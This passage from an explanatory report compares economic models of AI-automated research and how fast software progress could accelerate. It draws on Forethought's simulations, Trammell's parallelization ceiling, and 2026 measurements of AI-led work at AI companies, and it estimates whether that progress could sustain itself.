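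The simulations also include a ceiling on software improvement, since no software could make a pocket calculator think like an expert. Forethought estimates that the ceiling lies 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates beyond the point where AI takes over research. One argument for placing it that far away is that a person learns using roughly 10²⁴ brain operations, while training the first AI to automate research might take 10²⁸. Another is that human learning is itself far from ideal, since people don't live long enough to study for thousands of years. In the model, *r* falls steadily as software approaches the ceiling. Starting from 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way there, and progress then slows.

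Forethought estimates about a 60% chance of at least three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of at least ten years. It estimates the chances of the same amounts of progress within four months at about 40% and 10%. ChatGPT came three years after GPT-2, which mostly produced rambling text. Forethought doubts that progress could average 30 times its recent speed over a year without a completely new approach to AI.

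If these numbers are right, a fast takeoff is a serious possibility but not the default. The numbers could be too low, because computing power would probably keep growing, or too high, because less capable AI will already have found many of the easier improvements. However, Forethought got similar results from a version of its model in which AI took over the research gradually.

An earlier report, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), considers another obstacle. A company may need months to train each new model, however fast its researchers think. The report argues that better software also lets training and experiments use less compute, so both could take less and less time. The simulations gave much the same results when part of every improvement went into shortening training. But if a company uses the saved compute to make its leading models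 more capable, it can't run more near-frontier experiments, and Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic version still applies.

The same report cites a study of algorithms in general over several decades as a reason not to assume that software will always improve quickly. On very large problems, about a quarter of the types of algorithm took less than a year on average to double in efficiency, but nearly half hardly improved.

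### The slowed-down company

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland ask how much worse a company would do if its researchers were slower, fewer and less able. They argue that a similar change in the other direction should help about as much as this one would hurt.

| | Slow company | Normal company | Automated company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
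| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | Median at today's leading companies | Typical of a leading company after rapid hiring | Level of the world's best 100 |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing, in chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

The automated company represents one calendar year at a firm whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. The researchers experience that year as 50 years, so the firm's 10 million chips seem to them to run 50 times more slowly, like 200,000 chips at normal speed. All three companies therefore have the same total computing power and differ only in their researchers.

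Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that the normal company would need at most a tenth of its year to match what the slow company achieves. The step from the normal company to the automated one is at least as large, so he expects the automated company to progress at least ten times faster than the normal one, and his best guess is 20 times. Anyone who thinks the slow company would be nearly helpless but the automated one would gain little has to explain why today's researchers happen to be at the point where more thinking stops helping. Beings who thought 50 times more slowly than people could wrongly make the same argument about their own laboratories.

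The formula for complements gives one possible explanation. With an elasticity of one half and equal weights, cutting the amount of thinking fiftyfold makes research about 25 times slower, while raising it fiftyfold makes research less than twice as fast. This asymmetry arises whenever the two inputs are roughly in balance, and a sensible company keeps them there by moving money between staff and chips until neither is the better purchase.

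One reply to this is that companies can balance the number of researchers against the number of chips, but they can't buy people who think 50 times faster at any price, so their spending is little evidence of how valuable speed is. Another is that computing for AI research has grown more than ten-millionfold since 2012 and remained useful, which suggests that the workable balance between researchers and chips isn't limited to a narrow range. This second reply is weaker if what matters is the number of near-frontier experiments, which may hardly have grown.

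The slow company may also do badly because it has 625,000 chips per researcher but uses today's methods, which suit a very different ratio. A company that had always worked under such conditions would have automated far more of its experiments and designed its training runs to finish within days. It would lose less than the imagined company does, so the argument would predict a smaller gain from automation. Greenblatt and Lifland offer the comparison as a way to check intuitions, but its figures of 10 and 20 are also intuitive estimates.

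### Trammell's limit on dividing research

In the standard model, the parallelization penalty reduces how much each extra researcher contributes, but every one still adds something. The economist Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, thinks this is implausible for very large numbers of researchers. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, make and test improvements, probably several times over. The standard model implies that enough researchers could do it. Under that model, with Forethought's middle estimates and fixed computing power, finishing a year's software progress in ten minutes would take about five million billion times as many researchers.

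Trammell therefore adds a ceiling that depends on what he calls parallelization technology, the tools and methods for dividing work, coordinating it and combining the results. Whichever is scarcer, researchers or the ability to use them all at once, sets the pace of research. A simulator that lets engineers test many factory changes at once raises the ceiling, as does software for managing teams of AI agents. He thinks the ceiling rarely mattered in the past because researchers were scarce, but AI could make them abundant very quickly.

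He distinguishes three cases:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the supply of research effort, the standard model's result stands.
- If it improves more slowly than that, but still faster than technology as a whole, an explosion happens but takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate but can't make it rise indefinitely.

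Historical growth rates alone aren't enough to tell these cases apart. If software had improved more slowly than the research effort behind it, there would be no explosion with or without the ceiling. But if it had improved faster, as Forethought's figures suggest, the outcome would still depend on how quickly the ceiling rises.

Trammell points out that a model with 10 trillion one-bit parameters has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings, far more than anyone could store, let alone test. So a company couldn't run every possible experiment at once, as some people reply it could if it had enough chips. Training runs also contain long chains of calculations in which each depends on the one before. Adding chips doesn't speed up these chains, though using faster chips does.

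Trammell thinks copies of an AI could bring a large one-off rise in the ceiling, because they might be much easier to coordinate than people. But he also thinks today's copies are too alike, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He still thinks an explosion is probable after full automation, and he lists ways for AI to speed up research that don't depend on the number of copies, such as better judgement about what to try.

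No one has measured how fast the maximum number of AI agents that can usefully work on one problem rises. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem for the same length of time, such as making NanoGPT, a small program for training language models, run more efficiently. Researchers would look for the group size at which additional agents mostly repeat each other's work, and test how far better coordination tools raise it. Keeping the time fixed helps separate the effect of adding agents from the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. In existing experiments, extra agents often stopped helping after the first few, but the groups were far too small to answer the question. NanoGPT experiments are quick and cheap, so even a good result might not apply to research on the largest models.

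### Measurements from 2026

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February, but it had not seen a sustained twofold acceleration. The two findings are compatible. If that 26% took no time and the rest went at its old pace, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to 1/0.74, or about 1.35 times. This is only a rough check, because AI also helps with work that people lead, and a share of the work isn't the same as a share of the time. Anthropic also used its own models to rate who led the work.

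The rise from 1% to 26% matters more for forecasts than the speed-up so far. By the same formula, if AI took over half the work, the pace would at most double, and if it took over 90%, the pace would increase at most tenfold. A company could therefore see little acceleration for a long time, then much more as AI takes over the remaining tasks.

The most direct test of whether progress is feeding on itself comes from Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They multiply three quantities, and acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than one:

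1. How much software efficiency improves for a given rise in research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they use a value of 1.
2. How much better software raises AI's capabilities. They measure capability on Epoch AI's index, which combines the results of many tests, and use a value of 6.5. On this estimate, a tripling of efficiency adds about seven points.
3. How much each extra point on the index raises the productivity of AI research.

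The last of these must be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, for the product to reach one. Cunningham and colleagues use the gains that AI engineers report to estimate that it has been around 9% since coding agents appeared. That makes the product about 0.59.

Feedback of this strength still speeds up research. A lasting boost from outside, such as more staff, leads to a series of further boosts, each 0.59 times as large as the one before. Together with the original, they add up to about 2.4 times the original boost. Because this total is finite, the acceleration stops when the outside boosts stop.

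The estimate is very sensitive to the first quantity. The studies that Cunningham and colleagues list estimate the yearly gain in software efficiency at anywhere from threefold or less to tenfold. If efficiency rises tenfold a year while research effort only triples, the first quantity is 2.1, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the acceleration is already sustaining itself. But research effort may be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used for coding by its own models had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort also rises tenfold a year, the threshold returns to 15%.

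The 9% figure is no more reliable, because it depends on engineers' estimates of their own productivity. In a survey by the evaluation group METR, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff reported roughly a fourfold gain with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic also counted about eight times as many lines of merged code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. All these figures have been rising, and Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

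Even if the product passed one, it might not stay above one. AI may be much better at improving some parts of the software than others. If a system has two parts that use equal amounts of computing and AI can improve only one, the system will always need at least half as much computing as before. Some parts also have little room for improvement. A program that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Progress could therefore come in spurts that end once the easy improvements have been made. It might also speed up much more in skills that computers can check easily, such as coding and mathematics, than in other work.

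These calculations leave out the revenue from better AI, which companies can spend on more chips. Cunningham and colleagues expect this feedback to be slower, but it could relieve the shortage of computing power that limits a software-only explosion.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a model from October, separates two kinds of improvement that other models tend to merge. AI researchers can need less computing, so that the same chips run more of them, or they can become able to do more research tasks. The model treats these tasks as complements, so even an enormous number of copies can't make up for tasks that only people can do, just as unlimited thinking can't make up for missing experiments. The model deliberately leaves out shortages of computing for training and experiments, so it can show when AI could replace human researchers but not whether a lack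 of chips would then stop the acceleration.

### Which advantages the models count

Most of the models cover only some of the five advantages: speed, knowledge, working memory, copies and the testing of many candidates.

| Model | Advantages it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Speed explosion | Speed | The other four, and the time needed to build computers |
| Forethought's simulations | Speed and copies at the start, and later improvements of every kind as an equivalent number of copies | Any separate effect of knowledge or working memory |
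| Whitfill and Wu | Copies, and testing as far as computing power allows | Speed, knowledge and working memory |
| Slowed-down company | Speed, copies and general ability | How progress changes after the first speed-up |
| Trammell's ceiling | Copies and how well they divide the work | Speed and better judgement, which he discusses separately |
| Cunningham and colleagues | All five, as far as they raise one capability score | Which of the five is responsible |
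| *Efficiency vs Capability* | Copies, and the range of tasks they can do | Computing for experiments |

In AI research, testing a new idea usually means running an experiment on a computer. The advantage of testing many candidates therefore depends on computing power, which most of these models hold fixed. A company can think of a million changes to a training method, but it can test only as many as its chips allow, unless better software reduces the computing power each test needs.

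None of the models has a separate term for knowledge or working memory. One researcher Forethought interviewed suggested that AI could review the entire research literature, which no person can do. If this helped it avoid experiments that were bound to fail, the same chips would produce more progress, and computing power would be less of a limit than past spending on human researchers suggests. Nobody has yet measured how many experiments AI could avoid this way.

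The largest calculable difference comes from how a forecast treats speed. Whitfill and Wu count researchers without distinguishing them by speed. If a forecaster using their model entered an AI that thinks 30 times faster as 30 ordinary copies, a parallelization exponent of 0.6 would reduce its contribution from 30 to 7.7, before accounting for any shortage of computing power.
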